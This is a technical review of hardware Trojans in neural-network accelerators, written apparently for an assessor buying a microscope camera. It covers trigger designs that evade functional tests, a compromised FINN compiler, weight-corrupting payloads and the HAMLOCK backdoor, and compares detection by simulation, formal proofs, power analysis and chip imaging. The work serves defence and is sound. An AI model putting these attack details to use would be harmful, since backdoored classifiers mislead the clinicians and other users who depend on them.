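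Grailoo, Leier and Pagliarini, in *Hardware Trojans for Confidence Reduction and Misclassifications on Neural Networks*, designed eight Trojans that need no access to the model. They report a 100% success rate on MNIST for every goal. One goal was to reduce the network's confidence, so this does not mean a 100% loss of accuracy. The score of the correct class can fall without another class overtaking it, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Lower confidence could still matter if the camera sends low-confidence images to a pathologist, who might suddenly have far more to check.

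Ranking weights by sensitivity is useful mainly when the attacker can change only a few of them, because a few random changes usually do little harm. A Trojan that can alter the class scores or erase most of a layer doesn't need the ranking, and protecting only the sensitive weights would leave the classifier exposed to it.

### Larger networks and transformers

The FPGA results above come from small networks with at most ten classes. Frman and colleagues did not test transformers, and they expect SBWS would need changes to work on very large models.

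Galil and colleagues provide the best evidence for larger image classifiers. Their sign flips made the accuracy of 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 collapse on ImageNet. They also attacked three networks trained on four other datasets (textures, aircraft, food and cars). Flipping the signs of five weights, chosen without any data, removed at least 85% of the original accuracy in every combination of network and dataset they reported. The weakness therefore doesn't seem specific to ImageNet or to networks with only a few classes.

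These experiments altered stored weights in software. They show that large classifiers have weights sensitive enough to be worth attacking, but a Trojan would still have to reach those weights in an accelerator and corrupt them at the right time. This is harder in a large network because its weights usually have to share the accelerator's registers.

Amgain and colleagues tested a hardware Trojan with ImageNet, but it was a backdoor that left accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged, so their results are little help in estimating how far a Trojan could lower accuracy.

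Researchers are starting to study Trojans in transformer accelerators. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *IEEE Micro* on attacks against transformer, CNN and systolic accelerators, and describe the loss of accuracy as severe. They don't give a figure or say whether the attacks target sensitive weights.

No published experiment appears to have used a Trojan on a real accelerator to corrupt ranked weights in an ImageNet-scale classifier or a vision transformer and measured accuracy on ordinary images. For a large network, an assessor can extrapolate by combining the software results of Galil and colleagues with the FPGA result for LeNet-5. It would be safer to simulate the weight changes on the network in question, using the accelerator's number format, and then check whether a Trojan in that accelerator could make them.

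## Triggers and why functional tests miss them

None of these losses occur until the Trojan's trigger fires. A company that buys an accelerator normally runs a functional test, feeding in known inputs and checking the outputs. The test can expose a Trojan only if the trigger fires during the test and someone checks the outputs closely enough to see the damage. A trigger as rare as the one Frman and colleagues describe would probably go undetected in a test of 10,000 images, but probably not in one that ran overnight.

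### What can fire a trigger

A combinational trigger depends only on the signals in the circuit at one moment. A sequential trigger also depends on earlier events, so it needs memory. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) gives an example in which the combinational Trojan acts when two internal signals are both 1, while the sequential one uses the same signals to drive a counter. Testers learn nothing new about a combinational trigger by repeating an input, but a sequential trigger may stay inactive for a thousand repetitions and fire on the next.

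Many triggers respond to rare values of internal signals. Frman and colleagues propose combining several signals that seldom change. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) lists other candidates, such as an uncommon exchange of control signals between two blocks. A tester who doesn't know which signals matter has to try a wide variety of inputs.

How rare a signal is depends on the data. One example trigger in the 2025 paper fires when the second half of a byte mirrors the first half. Of the 256 possible bytes, 16 have this pattern, so random data would fire the trigger about once every 16 bytes, although a comment in the code describes the pattern as rare.

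A counter trigger fires after a set number of images, clock cycles or other events. *Bomberman* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues) calls Trojans of this kind "ticking timebombs". The tester can use any images, but has to run the device for long enough without resetting it, because a reset normally returns the counter to zero.

Other triggers need a particular pattern in the image. In the attack by Amgain and colleagues, the attacker retunes the network slightly so that a few neurons give unusually high outputs when the pattern is present. The Trojan monitors those neurons and adds a large amount to one class score when all of them exceed their thresholds. A tester is very unlikely to find the pattern by chance and cannot try every possible image, since there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ even at 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness.

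Attackers can also combine these events. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues built a trigger that fires a set number of clock cycles after a specific sequence of inputs. A tester would have to supply that sequence and then keep the circuit running until the trigger fired.

### The chance that a test fires the trigger

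Suppose a trigger fires on each input with probability $p$, independently of all the others. It stays silent for one input with probability $1-p$ and for $n$ inputs with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that it fires at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Frman and colleagues state a rate of 1 in 100,000 inputs. The table applies the formula to tests of different lengths and shows how long a microscope camera would take to classify the same number of images at 30 a second.

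| Images tested | Expected firings | Chance of at least one | Time at 30 images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 5.6 minutes |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% | 56 minutes |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95.0% | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 9.3 hours |

A test on 10,000 images, the size of the standard Fashion-MNIST test set, would miss this trigger nine times out of ten, but a test on a million would almost certainly activate it. On real hardware, the CIFAR-10 accelerator in *FINN-Tro* classifies 1,995 images a second, so it would process a million in under nine minutes.

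Firing the trigger doesn't necessarily expose the Trojan. If the damage lasts for only one image, each firing adds at most one wrong answer to the test, and nobody would investigate that. To detect this, the tester has to compare individual outputs with correct ones as well as checking overall accuracy.

A Trojan that triggers on 1 in 100,000 images can pass a short acceptance test, but in use the camera's trigger would fire about once every 56 minutes. If it caused a large loss of accuracy that lasted until someone restarted the camera, users would probably notice on the first day. If it affected only the image that fired the trigger, the Trojan would make the camera misclassify at most about nine of the 864,000 images in an eight-hour day.

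The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. Consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames of one slide might be little more likely to activate the trigger than a single frame. Running the same 10,000 images a hundred times isn't equivalent to testing a million independent inputs either. The repetition could activate a counter-based trigger by reaching its limit, but a combinational trigger that didn't activate on the first run wouldn't activate on later ones.

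The formula also applies only if the test images resemble those in use. A laboratory's clean, well-lit samples may never produce a signal that appears daily in a hospital with a different stain or an older lamp. If the trigger is a secret image pattern, $p$ is essentially zero in the test and can be whatever the attacker wants in the field, so the formula isn't useful for such triggers.

### Doubts about the 1 in 100,000 figure

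Frman and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the trigger rate of 1 in 100,000. They looked for signals that changed value less than 1% of the time in a simulation with a million random inputs. If the trigger fires at that rate on such inputs, it should have fired about ten times in the simulation. An owner who ran a similar simulation and checked the outputs would have a good chance of seeing the effect.

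The figure may not refer to images. The text gives the probability as "1 in 100,000 inputs", but a table in the preprint labels it "netlist", the term for the list of a circuit's gates and connections. That label could mean the probability is per clock cycle. If so, at the preprint's clock speed of 1 GHz, the trigger would fire about 10,000 times a second, and almost any test would set it off.

Frman and colleagues take the trigger's signals from the circuitry that stores and reads the weights. In a classifier with fixed weights, this circuitry normally handles the same numbers in the same order for every image, so a trigger that depended only on those numbers would fire on every image or on none. To fire on 1 image in 100,000, the trigger would need a signal that varies with the image, and the preprint doesn't identify one.

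### The compromised compiler in FINN-Tro

*FINN-Tro*, from September 2026, shows how a test can miss a trigger that is not rare. The FINN compiler simplifies the trained network, assigns a hardware block to each layer and generates C++ code for the blocks. Another tool then turns the code into a circuit. Ahmed and colleagues altered the compiler so that it inserts a Trojan into the code for the last layer.

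The last layer normally sends its ten class scores straight to a block that picks the highest. In the altered accelerator, the scores first pass through the Trojan, which counts images and changes the scores when the trigger fires. The most damaging version adds 255 to the score of class 3, so the block always picks class 3. Other versions subtract from that score or swap the scores of two classes.

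To verify a network, FINN's compiler can simulate it in Python, in C++ and as a generated circuit, in most cases one layer or operation at a time, according to the *Functional Verification* page of FINN's documentation. The build settings include one file for the test input and one for the expected output. Ahmed and colleagues report that verification supports only a single input and resets the design's state each time.

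The check misses the Trojan because the Trojan's counter was set to fire on the fifth image, while each check restarts the count and supplies only one image. Even a thousand separate checks would not trigger the Trojan, although the simulated circuit contains all of it.

On the FPGA board, the persistent version of the Trojan that favours class 3 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.19% to 10.00%. The 10% still classified correctly are the images that belong to class 3. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12%.

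The periodic version changes the scores only on every fifth image, so its accuracy should be an average of four clean answers and one corrupted answer:

$$\frac{4 \times 84.19 + 10.00}{5} = 69.35$$

Ahmed and colleagues measured 69.80%. The same calculation works for the other payloads, using the measured persistent accuracy in place of 10.00.

| Network and change to the scores | Persistent, measured | Periodic, predicted | Periodic, measured |
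|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, add to class 3 | 10.00% | 69.35% | 69.80% |
| CIFAR-10, swap two classes | 68.97% | 81.15% | 81.38% |
| CIFAR-10, subtract from class 3 | 78.84% | 83.12% | 83.29% |
| MNIST, add to class 3 | 10.12% | 76.39% | 76.20% |
| MNIST, swap two classes | 74.74% | 89.32% | 89.67% |
| MNIST, subtract from class 3 | 84.33% | 91.23% | 91.43% |

All six predictions are within half a percentage point of the measured values. Small differences are expected because the Trojan hits one particular fifth of the images, and the clean network may be slightly more or less accurate on those than on the rest. The agreement suggests that the triggers worked as described and that a periodic trigger affects only the image being classified when it fires.

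The Trojan is hard to detect only if testers rely on FINN's own check. Running the usual test images on the finished board would show that accuracy had fallen to 10%. The mildest version, which subtracts from the class 3 score on every fifth CIFAR-10 image, is harder to notice because it lowers accuracy by only 0.90 percentage points. In a set of 10,000 images, it alters the scores of 2,000 but causes a net loss of only 90 correct answers, so comparing scores would reveal it much more clearly than comparing accuracy.

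A trigger with a larger count would also not fire during an ordinary test set. The hardware could pass a test of 10,000 images, run without a reset, and still contain a counter that fires on the 10,001st. Ahmed and colleagues leave evaluating possible countermeasures to future work.

### Searching for inputs that fire the trigger

Testing with random images is an inefficient way to find a trigger that depends on rare internal signal values. In logic testing, engineers simulate the circuit to find signals that rarely take a certain value, then compute inputs that produce those values. If the trigger fires and its payload changes an output, comparing that output with the expected one exposes the Trojan.

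*TroLL* (2023) describes two ways to choose the inputs. MERO flips input bits one at a time until each rare signal has taken its rare value a set number of times, which makes it more likely that several rare values will coincide. TARMAC instead works out which rare values can occur together and generates inputs that produce many of them at once.

The number of possible signal combinations limits both methods. If a trigger uses four of a circuit's 1,000 rare signals, there are about 41 billion possible sets. In an example from *DETERRENT* (2022), a tester who doesn't know which signals the trigger uses needs up to 20 million test patterns to guarantee that it fires. *AdaTest* (2022), which uses reinforcement learning to generate tests, describes earlier methods as slow and hard to apply to large circuits.

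A mismatch in a logic test shows that the circuit is faulty, though engineers still have to find out whether the fault is deliberate. If there are no mismatches, the test shows only that the circuit gave correct outputs for the patterns tried. Logic testing also can't find a Trojan that leaves the outputs correct, such as one that leaks weights through the chip's power consumption.

Frman and colleagues claim that MERO and AdaTest can't detect their Trojan because a neural network has millions of neurons and weights, but they report no experiment with either tool. The argument also confuses the size of the network with the size of the circuit. An accelerator that uses the same processing elements for every layer doesn't need more of them when the network grows, and most of the weights are in memory. The circuit may still be too large for these tools, but the number of weights alone doesn't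 show that.

### Simulation against a trusted reference

Engineers usually test a design before fabrication by simulating it and comparing its outputs with those of a golden reference, a design known to be free of Trojans. The camera company may have no trusted circuit for comparison, but it can run its own quantised network in software to calculate the correct scores for any image. If the accelerator and the software both use integer arithmetic and the same rounding rules, their scores should match exactly.

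The software reference must not come from the supplier's tools, since a compromised tool could alter both sides of the comparison. It must also be quantised, because even a Trojan-free accelerator would show many small differences from a floating-point network, and these could easily mask a Trojan's effect.

Simulation is slow, which limits how many images it can cover. A simulator that runs 1,000 clock cycles a second needs more than 11 days to reproduce one second of a 1 GHz chip. Bigger circuits usually take even longer to simulate. Simulation tests the design files, so it can't reveal a change that a foundry made afterwards.

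Chen and colleagues tried simulation on their own Trojans, in work presented at the chip verification conference DVCon. They simulated their circuit, which recognises handwritten digits with 99.64% accuracy, for seven days on randomly chosen images, and the trigger never fired. They don't say how many images they used or how likely the trigger was to fire on each one, so an assessor can't use the result to decide how long a simulation should run.

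They then activated the trigger deliberately and tested each Trojan on 5,000 images. The Trojans replace pixel values or weights before they reach the convolution. Replacing one of the nine pixel paths lowered accuracy only to 96.96%, while replacing five lowered it to 45.42% and replacing all nine to 11.4%. Replacing the data on the weight path lowered accuracy the most, to 6.32%, which is somewhat worse than guessing.

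Another of their Trojans leaked the weights through the circuit's outputs. Accuracy stayed at 99.64%, so the circuit would have passed an accuracy test even with the trigger on.

### Proving that data takes the right path

Formal verification replaces test cases with mathematical proof. An engineer states a property that the circuit must always have, and software either proves it or produces a counterexample, a case where the circuit violates the property. Because the analysis covers all the inputs that the engineer's assumptions allow, it doesn't depend on a test happening to activate the trigger.

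Chen and colleagues used a commercial tool, JasperGold, to check the paths that data can take through the circuit. Weights should reach the convolution from the circuit's weight memory, so they checked whether data could reach the convolution without passing through that memory. To find leaks, they checked whether data could get from the memory to the circuit's output without passing through the convolution. The tool found every Trojan, in an average of 0.3 seconds, and displayed the illegal path each time.

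The formal check had an advantage in the comparison with seven days of fruitless simulation, because Chen and colleagues wrote the assertions, the formal statements of these properties, by hand and knew what their Trojans did. Someone checking an unfamiliar accelerator would first need a trustworthy specification to learn which paths are legitimate.

A path check may also miss a Trojan that corrupts a weight without rerouting it. With the SBWS payload that resets a register, for example, the weight still comes from memory along the normal route. To catch this type of Trojan, an engineer could add a property requiring the number at the multiplier to equal the number memory last supplied for it. The DVCon experiments didn't include a Trojan of this type.

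### Equivalence checking and self-consistency

Equivalence checking proves that two designs give the same outputs for all inputs, or finds an input on which they differ. If the camera company trusts the design house's circuit description, it can use this method to confirm that later design tools added nothing. But if the design house put the Trojan in the original description, both versions contain it and the check passes.

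The ideal check would compare the company's own network with the finished circuit, but Ahmed and colleagues report that tools like FINN typically lack a robust way to do this. Proofs about circuits with many multipliers can also take more time or memory than is available.

Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, avoid the need for a trusted design by comparing two copies of the suspect circuit. Both copies receive the same inputs from a certain moment on, but their histories before then may differ. In an accelerator whose result depends only on the current input, these histories shouldn't affect the result. If one copy has a triggered Trojan and the other a dormant one, their behaviour will differ at some point.

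The software can start each copy in any internal state, so it doesn't have to work through the events that lead to that state. It can start with a counter already at its limit, so a counter that would take years to fire is no harder to handle than one that fires on the fifth image. The method then follows the inputs through the circuit one clock cycle at a time, proving at each step that the two copies agree.

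This comparison would miss a payload that affects nothing downstream of the inputs, so the method ends by listing any signals that the proofs didn't cover, for an engineer to inspect. In one benchmark, where a counter starts a circuit that drains the battery, only this final check found the Trojan.

Duque Antón and colleagues tested 28 encryption accelerators containing sequential Trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection of test circuits, and detected every Trojan. Each proof took 1 to 3 seconds. The Trojan-free versions passed after the researchers resolved two false alarms.

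An image classifier should also give the same scores for the same image whatever came before, so the method suits it in principle. It would catch the counter in *FINN-Tro*, since one copy could start at the fifth image and the other at the first. But the experiments covered only encryption circuits and one serial-port circuit, which are much smaller than most neural network accelerators. The engineer would also have to specify that both copies start with the same weights, because different weights would give different scores even in a chip without a Trojan. The proof should then show that the weights stay the same, or it could miss a Trojan that changes them.

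The method doesn't cover combinational triggers. If a secret pattern in the current image activates the Trojan, both copies receive the pattern and give the same wrong answer. Duque Antón and colleagues excluded three benchmarks that have such triggers.

*Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition* (Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues, 2021) adapts an earlier method, A-QED, to large accelerators. A-QED checks whether identical inputs within a sequence always produce identical outputs. It timed out after 12 hours on NVDLA, an NVIDIA neural network accelerator with about 16 million logic gates. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore divide an accelerator into smaller functional parts and check each one separately.

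The verification method found every fault that conventional simulation had found in 109 faulty versions of various accelerators, some with more than 200 million gates. Finding them took less than 30 minutes at worst for the very large designs. Verifying the large industrial designs took one person-month instead of nine.

These were design errors, however, and a Trojan may stay dormant for much longer than an ordinary error. A-QED uses bounded model checking, which examines the circuit's behaviour over a limited number of steps. Duque Antón and colleagues consider A-QED ineffective against Trojans because a long trigger sequence can extend past that limit. A clean result is evidence only about the steps checked, so an assessor should ask how many there were.

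Trippel and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to verify exhaustively that a design is free of all possible Trojans. The successful formal proofs are consistent with this because each covers only a particular kind of trigger or property. They also apply only to the circuit description, so they can't rule out a later change at the foundry.

### Tests to add for an accelerator

The camera company can use several of these ideas without formal tools, by testing the device it receives:

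- Run the device for a long time without resetting it or turning it off. This gives counters a chance to fire and gradual changes time to build up.
- Compare all the class scores with those of the quantised network in software. A corrupted weight can change the scores of many images before it changes any answers.
- Insert a few fixed images at irregular intervals throughout the run. The device should give each one exactly the same scores every time, so this test needs neither labels nor a trusted reference.
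- Include images from the hospitals that will use the camera, in their natural order, and keep them from the supplier. They are more likely than laboratory images to produce the signals that occur in use.
- Repeat the tests whenever a new compiler version or FPGA configuration file changes the hardware.

Long test runs are particularly important for catching Trojans that work slowly. Grimsholm and colleagues describe theirs as able to evade conventional testing, and IEEE attributes this to the tiny initial loss of accuracy. Neither public account lists the tests the researchers tried. An exact comparison of scores could reveal the drift as soon as one altered weight changes one score, even without a noticeable loss of accuracy. A test that restarts the device for every batch might never run long enough for a score to change.

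If $n$ independent images produce no mismatch, the company can be 95% confident that a random trigger's chance of firing on any one image is below about $3/n$. A twelve-hour test at 1,995 images a second covers about 86 million images, so a trigger that went undetected would probably fire less than once in 33 of the camera's eight-hour working days. But the company is unlikely to have 86 million independent images, and cropped or rotated copies of the same slides would justify less confidence.

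Repeated images are enough to test for a trigger that counts images, and the same 12-hour run would cover about 100 of the camera's working days. Supplying images faster does not make a counter of clock cycles reach its limit any sooner. At the 100 MHz clock speed of the boards in *FINN-Tro*, a 40-bit counter takes about three hours to reach its limit and a 50-bit counter takes 130 days. No practical test on the device can run long enough for every possible counter to reach its limit, so the company should also ask for a formal check that allows the design to start in any state.

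## Looking for the added circuitry in the chip

A Trojan that stays dormant during a functional test can pass it, but its circuitry is still in the chip. The extra gates take up space, draw power and can delay the signals that pass through them. An owner can look for these traces without triggering the Trojan, but the published Trojans are so small that ordinary measurements of power or speed would probably miss them. Imaging the circuit with an electron microscope is more reliable, but it destroys the chip.

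### Area, power, delay and layout

Engineers build most digital chips from standard cells, which are ready-made circuits for simple jobs such as inverting a signal or storing one bit. Filler cells, which compute nothing, occupy the gaps. A foundry can replace filler cells with a Trojan without changing the chip's size. Research papers give a Trojan's "area overhead" as a share of the circuitry, which an owner can check only by looking inside the chip or at its design files.

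Every gate leaks a little current when idle and draws more when its output switches, so a counter that runs constantly uses more power than a trigger whose inputs rarely change. An extra gate also delays a signal slightly, but this may not lower the chip's top clock speed if the signal is on a faster path, because the slowest path sets that speed. Frman and colleagues report that their accelerator kept its original clock speed.

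Some Trojans may not add any circuitry. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections* (2024) mentions earlier proposals for "zero overhead" changes to microprocessors. A chip with normal area and power figures could therefore still contain a Trojan.

### Reported overheads and their baselines

| Trojan | Reported overhead | Baseline | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBWS (Frman and colleagues) | 0.4% area, 0.3% power | An accelerator in the style of Eyeriss, without a gate count | Synthesis with a 45 nm cell library |
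| Gradual Trojans (Grimsholm and colleagues) | At most 136 lookup tables, about 0.30%; less than 0.025 W | About 45,000 lookup tables, judging by the percentage; no baseline power | LeNet-5 accelerator on an FPGA |
| HAMLOCK (Amgain and colleagues) | As low as 0.01% for area and power | Not stated with the figure | The lowest value reported |

These percentages can't be used to rank the Trojans by size, because the same circuit is a smaller share of a larger chip. A Trojan with 120 gates would be 0.4% of a design with 30,000 gates and 0.012% of one with a million. HAMLOCK and SBWS could therefore add circuits of similar size despite the fortyfold difference in their percentages. The 136 lookup tables in the second row can't be compared directly with a gate count, because a lookup table, the basic logic block of an FPGA, can do the work of several gates. The power figure in watts is hard to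 interpret without the chip's total power, since 0.025 W is 0.5% of 5 W but 5% of 0.5 W.

Frman and colleagues nevertheless rank their Trojan ahead of four earlier ones, which they list at 0.5% to 1.5%. Their own figures are also inconsistent. In one passage, 0.4% is the added area and 0.3% is the added power, but the comparison table lists 0.4% for zeroing and 0.3% for sign flips. Another passage puts the added power at less than 0.1%.

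The gate count doesn't fit either. The preprint gives 5 to 10 gates per targeted weight, so 12 weights would need at most 120 gates. But it also describes the accelerator as having millions of gates, and 0.4% of one million is 4,000, enough for at least 400 weights. Perhaps each "neuron attacked" in the experiments stands for many weights, in which case the Trojan is much larger than the preprint suggests.

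HAMLOCK's hardware can be small because the retuned network does most of the recognition of the attacker's image pattern. The hardware monitors at most three neurons, reading only the sign bit of each neuron's output in one version and the eight exponent bits in another. An SBWS Trojan has to reach every weight on its list, so its size grows with the list.

The number of added cells and the added power in watts are more useful to an assessor than a percentage, as long as the paper also gives the totals for the clean design.

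### How manufacturing variation hides a Trojan

Two chips made from the same design never draw exactly the same power, because their transistors differ slightly. Suppose the microscope camera's accelerator draws 2 W on average, with a standard deviation of 60 milliwatts (3%) between clean chips. A Trojan that increases power draw by 0.3% adds 6 milliwatts, a tenth of the standard deviation. A randomly chosen chip with the Trojan would draw more power than a randomly chosen clean chip only about 53% of the time.

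Measurement noise is a smaller problem, because a tester can measure the same chip many times and average the results. Averaging ten thousand independent measurements reduces random noise to a hundredth of its size. But it doesn't remove the chip's own deviation from the design, which is the same in every measurement.

A tester could compare whole batches instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each batch needs about

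$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

chips, where $d$ is the added power divided by the standard deviation. For the 6-milliwatt Trojan, $d$ is 0.1 and $n$ is about 1,570. For an overhead of 0.01%, $n$ is about 1.4 million. Even then, a difference between batches could come from a change in the factory's process.

Measuring a smaller part of the chip makes a Trojan easier to detect. If a tester can isolate a region that normally draws 20 milliwatts, the same 6 milliwatts raise its power by 30%. *A Siamese deep learning framework for efficient hardware Trojan detection* (Nasr, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that chooses test inputs likely to make an unknown Trojan switch more often, so that its effect stands out from the variation.

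Accelerators are hard to measure in this way because the signals from their many processing elements mix. Lee and colleagues describe this mixing as an obstacle to stealing weights, and it would also hinder an owner looking for a Trojan. If the owner could run the same calculation on one processing element at a time, they could compare the elements with each other, but this would miss a Trojan present in all of them.

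### The golden-reference problem

Most physical checks compare the suspect chip with a golden reference, which can be a trusted chip or a trusted layout file. The comparison fails if the supplier of the reference inserted the Trojan, because the Trojan is then in both. Using a second chip from the same production run as the reference doesn't help if the Trojan is in the masks, since every chip made with them has it.

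A Trojan added by a foundry will make the camera company's chip differ from the design house's layout file, but one added by the design house will not, because it will be in the file too. The useful comparison therefore depends on which party the company distrusts.

| Where the Trojan entered | Possible reference | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry, or transfer of files to it | The final layout file, if the design house is honest | Images of the chip, or electrical comparison with chips that passed imaging |
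| Design tools | The original circuit description | Equivalence checking |
| Design house or purchased block | No trusted circuit | Inspection of the netlist, formal checks, and comparison of class scores with the company's own network |
| FPGA configuration file | A configuration built separately with trusted tools | Comparison of the two configurations |

A microscope image of the FPGA's silicon would not reveal the Trojan in the ISQED study, because it would show only the general-purpose logic that every copy of the chip has. The 136 lookup tables the Trojan used are part of that logic, and they became malicious when the researchers loaded the configuration. Encryption protects many configuration files but also makes them harder for an owner to inspect.

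Some methods inspect the netlist without a golden reference. *A Cost-Driven Method for Deep-Learning-Based Hardware Trojan Detection* (2023) describes classifiers that calculate features from the netlist and learn which combinations are typical of Trojans. It describes these methods as flexible and needing few resources. In the studies that Nasr and colleagues review, such classifiers found 75% to 100% of the Trojans. These methods can catch a dishonest design house, but only if it hands over the real netlist. A classifier trained on known Trojans also may not recognise a new kind.

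### Comparing power measurements

A side channel is a physical effect, such as power consumption or electromagnetic radiation, that reveals something about a chip's internal activity. In the simplest test, the owner runs the same inputs on a trusted chip and a suspect one and compares their side-channel measurements. The test leaves the chip intact and can be quick, but it requires a trusted chip and careful signal processing.

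Nasr and colleagues used a Siamese network to try to avoid the need for a trusted chip. This kind of network passes two inputs through identical layers and learns whether they are alike. Each input was a series of 2,500 measurements from a public collection of power and electromagnetic recordings. The best of the three versions classified 86.78% of the samples correctly, and the other two reached 83.59% and 73.54%.

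The owner needs no golden copy of the chip under test, but the network learned from recordings labelled as Trojan-free or infected, so someone still had to know which chips were clean. The method is also too inaccurate to be used for accepting or rejecting chips. If the error rate were the same for clean and infected chips, the best version would wrongly flag about 132 of every 1,000 clean ones.

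In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) propose power measurements as a middle stage between functional tests and forensic examination. They use ChipWhisperer-Lite, a widely available measuring tool, to record a microcontroller's power consumption while it runs a standard task. A neural network learns what normal recordings look like and flags those that deviate. The method requires no examples of Trojans and no special features in the chip.

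The method still needs normal devices to learn from. If the same Trojan were dormant in all of them, the network would learn its power consumption as part of the normal pattern. Ageing and manufacturing differences can also make a genuine part look suspicious, as Thummala and colleagues acknowledge for electrical tests generally. The method is for microcontrollers, which do much less arithmetic in parallel than a neural network accelerator, so it may not work as well on the camera's chip.

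### Imaging the chip

Imaging can find a few altered cells among more than a million, because software checks each cell separately. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four real chips made with progressively smaller manufacturing processes. One team secretly changed the design files at ten random places per chip, and the other had to find where the chips and files no longer matched. In total, 40 of 3,410,580 cells differed.

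The second team worked in four steps:

1. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip to expose the lowest layer, where the cells are.
2. They took overlapping pictures with a scanning electron microscope and stitched them together.
3. They aligned the result with the layout file, which gives the position and type of every cell.
4. Software looked for logic cells where the file had filler, and compared each remaining cell with another of the same type.

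The researchers found all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones. The three misses were all on the chip with the smallest features. The software also raised 517 false alarms, a small number of images for a person to check. Dust or debris caused many of them.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) tests a better method on the same images. It relies on vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots. The software finds each cell type's pattern by combining 50 copies of the cell and keeping the spots that appear in most of them. It then flags a cell if another type's pattern fits clearly better than the pattern of the type named in the file.

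| Process | Cells | Replaced cells found, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 36 hours |

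The table includes only false alarms from the search for replaced cells. Dorschel and colleagues say their method reduces false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two. On the 65 nm chip, the software often misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias.

Finding all 24 replaced cells is a good result, but 24 is a small sample. Even if those cells were typical, the true miss rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. An attacker would also choose replacements more carefully than a team picking them at random.

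Dorschel and colleagues therefore looked for cells that do different jobs but have the same pattern of vias. They found five such pairs in the 28 nm cell library, one each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries, and none in the 65 nm library, although its closest pairs were 97% alike. In all five pairs at 28 nm, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. Better microscopes may not be enough to tell paired cells apart, because the cells themselves look almost the same. That may require more expensive imaging that shows how the manufacturer treated the silicon.

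Swapping two of these cells in the design of a small processor, which the researchers didn't manufacture, was enough to make its check on access rights always succeed. This swap has no trigger, so it is always active, and a functional test that attempted a forbidden access would expose it. Dorschel and colleagues expect that adding a trigger would take many more replacements, which would give an inspector more cells to find.

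The remedy adds little overhead if the designer applies it before manufacture. Excluding the nine cell types in the 28 nm pairs increased the processor's area by 0.013% and its power by 0.022%. A foundry could still insert one of the excluded cells, but that cell would no longer look like any that belongs in the design.

Both imaging studies assume the layout file can be trusted, so they cover Trojans added by the foundry but not those added by the design house. Imaging is also slow. Imaging less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip took 36 hours, so ten square millimetres would take about 16 days on one microscope at the same rate. The 2026 analysis took roughly another day on a laptop, including two to four hours of manual review. Thummala and colleagues estimate that forensic methods in general take days to weeks per device and require specialised equipment and expert staff.

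This imaging destroys the chip, so an owner can examine only a sample. One chip is enough if the foundry altered all of them. If it altered 1 in 100, a random sample of three has only a 3% chance of including an altered chip. The camera company could record the power consumption of a few chips before imaging them, then compare the remaining chips with the recordings from those that pass. X-ray imaging can leave a chip intact, but this level of detail has so far required X-rays from a particle accelerator. Infrared imaging shows less detail.

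### Claims that a Trojan is undetectable

Frman and colleagues argue that their Trojan is hard to find because it is tiny compared with the accelerator, its trigger is rare, and the design tools scatter its gates among the legitimate ones. They also state that it evades the Siamese detector of Nasr and colleagues, but they report no experiments with that detector or any other. That detector also gets 13% of its samples wrong, so evading it would be weak evidence that a Trojan is undetectable.

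A Trojan's small size relative to the chip hides it better from power measurements than from imaging. Variation between chips can mask an extra 6 milliwatts, but an extra cell is no harder to recognise among a million others. Scattering the gates makes little difference to imaging, because the software checks every position against the layout file.

The preprint's figures imply that a Trojan targeting five weights needs at least 25 gates. Suppose a foundry added them and the inspection missed half of the altered cells, as the 2023 method did with replaced cells at 28 nm. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 25 would be about 1 in 34 million. Carefully chosen look-alike cells would make the misses less independent. The calculation also doesn't apply if the design house inserted the Trojan.

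In the HAMLOCK paper, Amgain and colleagues tested the retuned network against existing backdoor defences and found that it evaded them. They also call the hardware "practically impossible to detect", arguing that its overhead is within normal manufacturing variation, that logic tests can't cover enough inputs and that side-channel analysis often needs special sensors on the chip. They did not run those hardware tests because they considered them impractical.

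Dorschel and colleagues make a narrower claim and support it with better evidence. They showed that software couldn't reliably distinguish certain cells in one set of images. They say they did not examine power measurements or functional tests.

The untested claims may be partly right, because large designs do strain the existing tools. Simulation, formal checks and imaging all take longer on a larger chip, and imaging also produces more false alarms. At the rate of the 2023 method on the 28 nm chip, ten million cells would produce about 2,450 false alarms. The SBWS Trojan also stays roughly the same size however large the accelerator is, so its share of the total power is smaller in a larger accelerator. It is reasonable to expect a routine acceptance test to miss the Trojan, but that is a much weaker claim than saying no practical inspection could find it.

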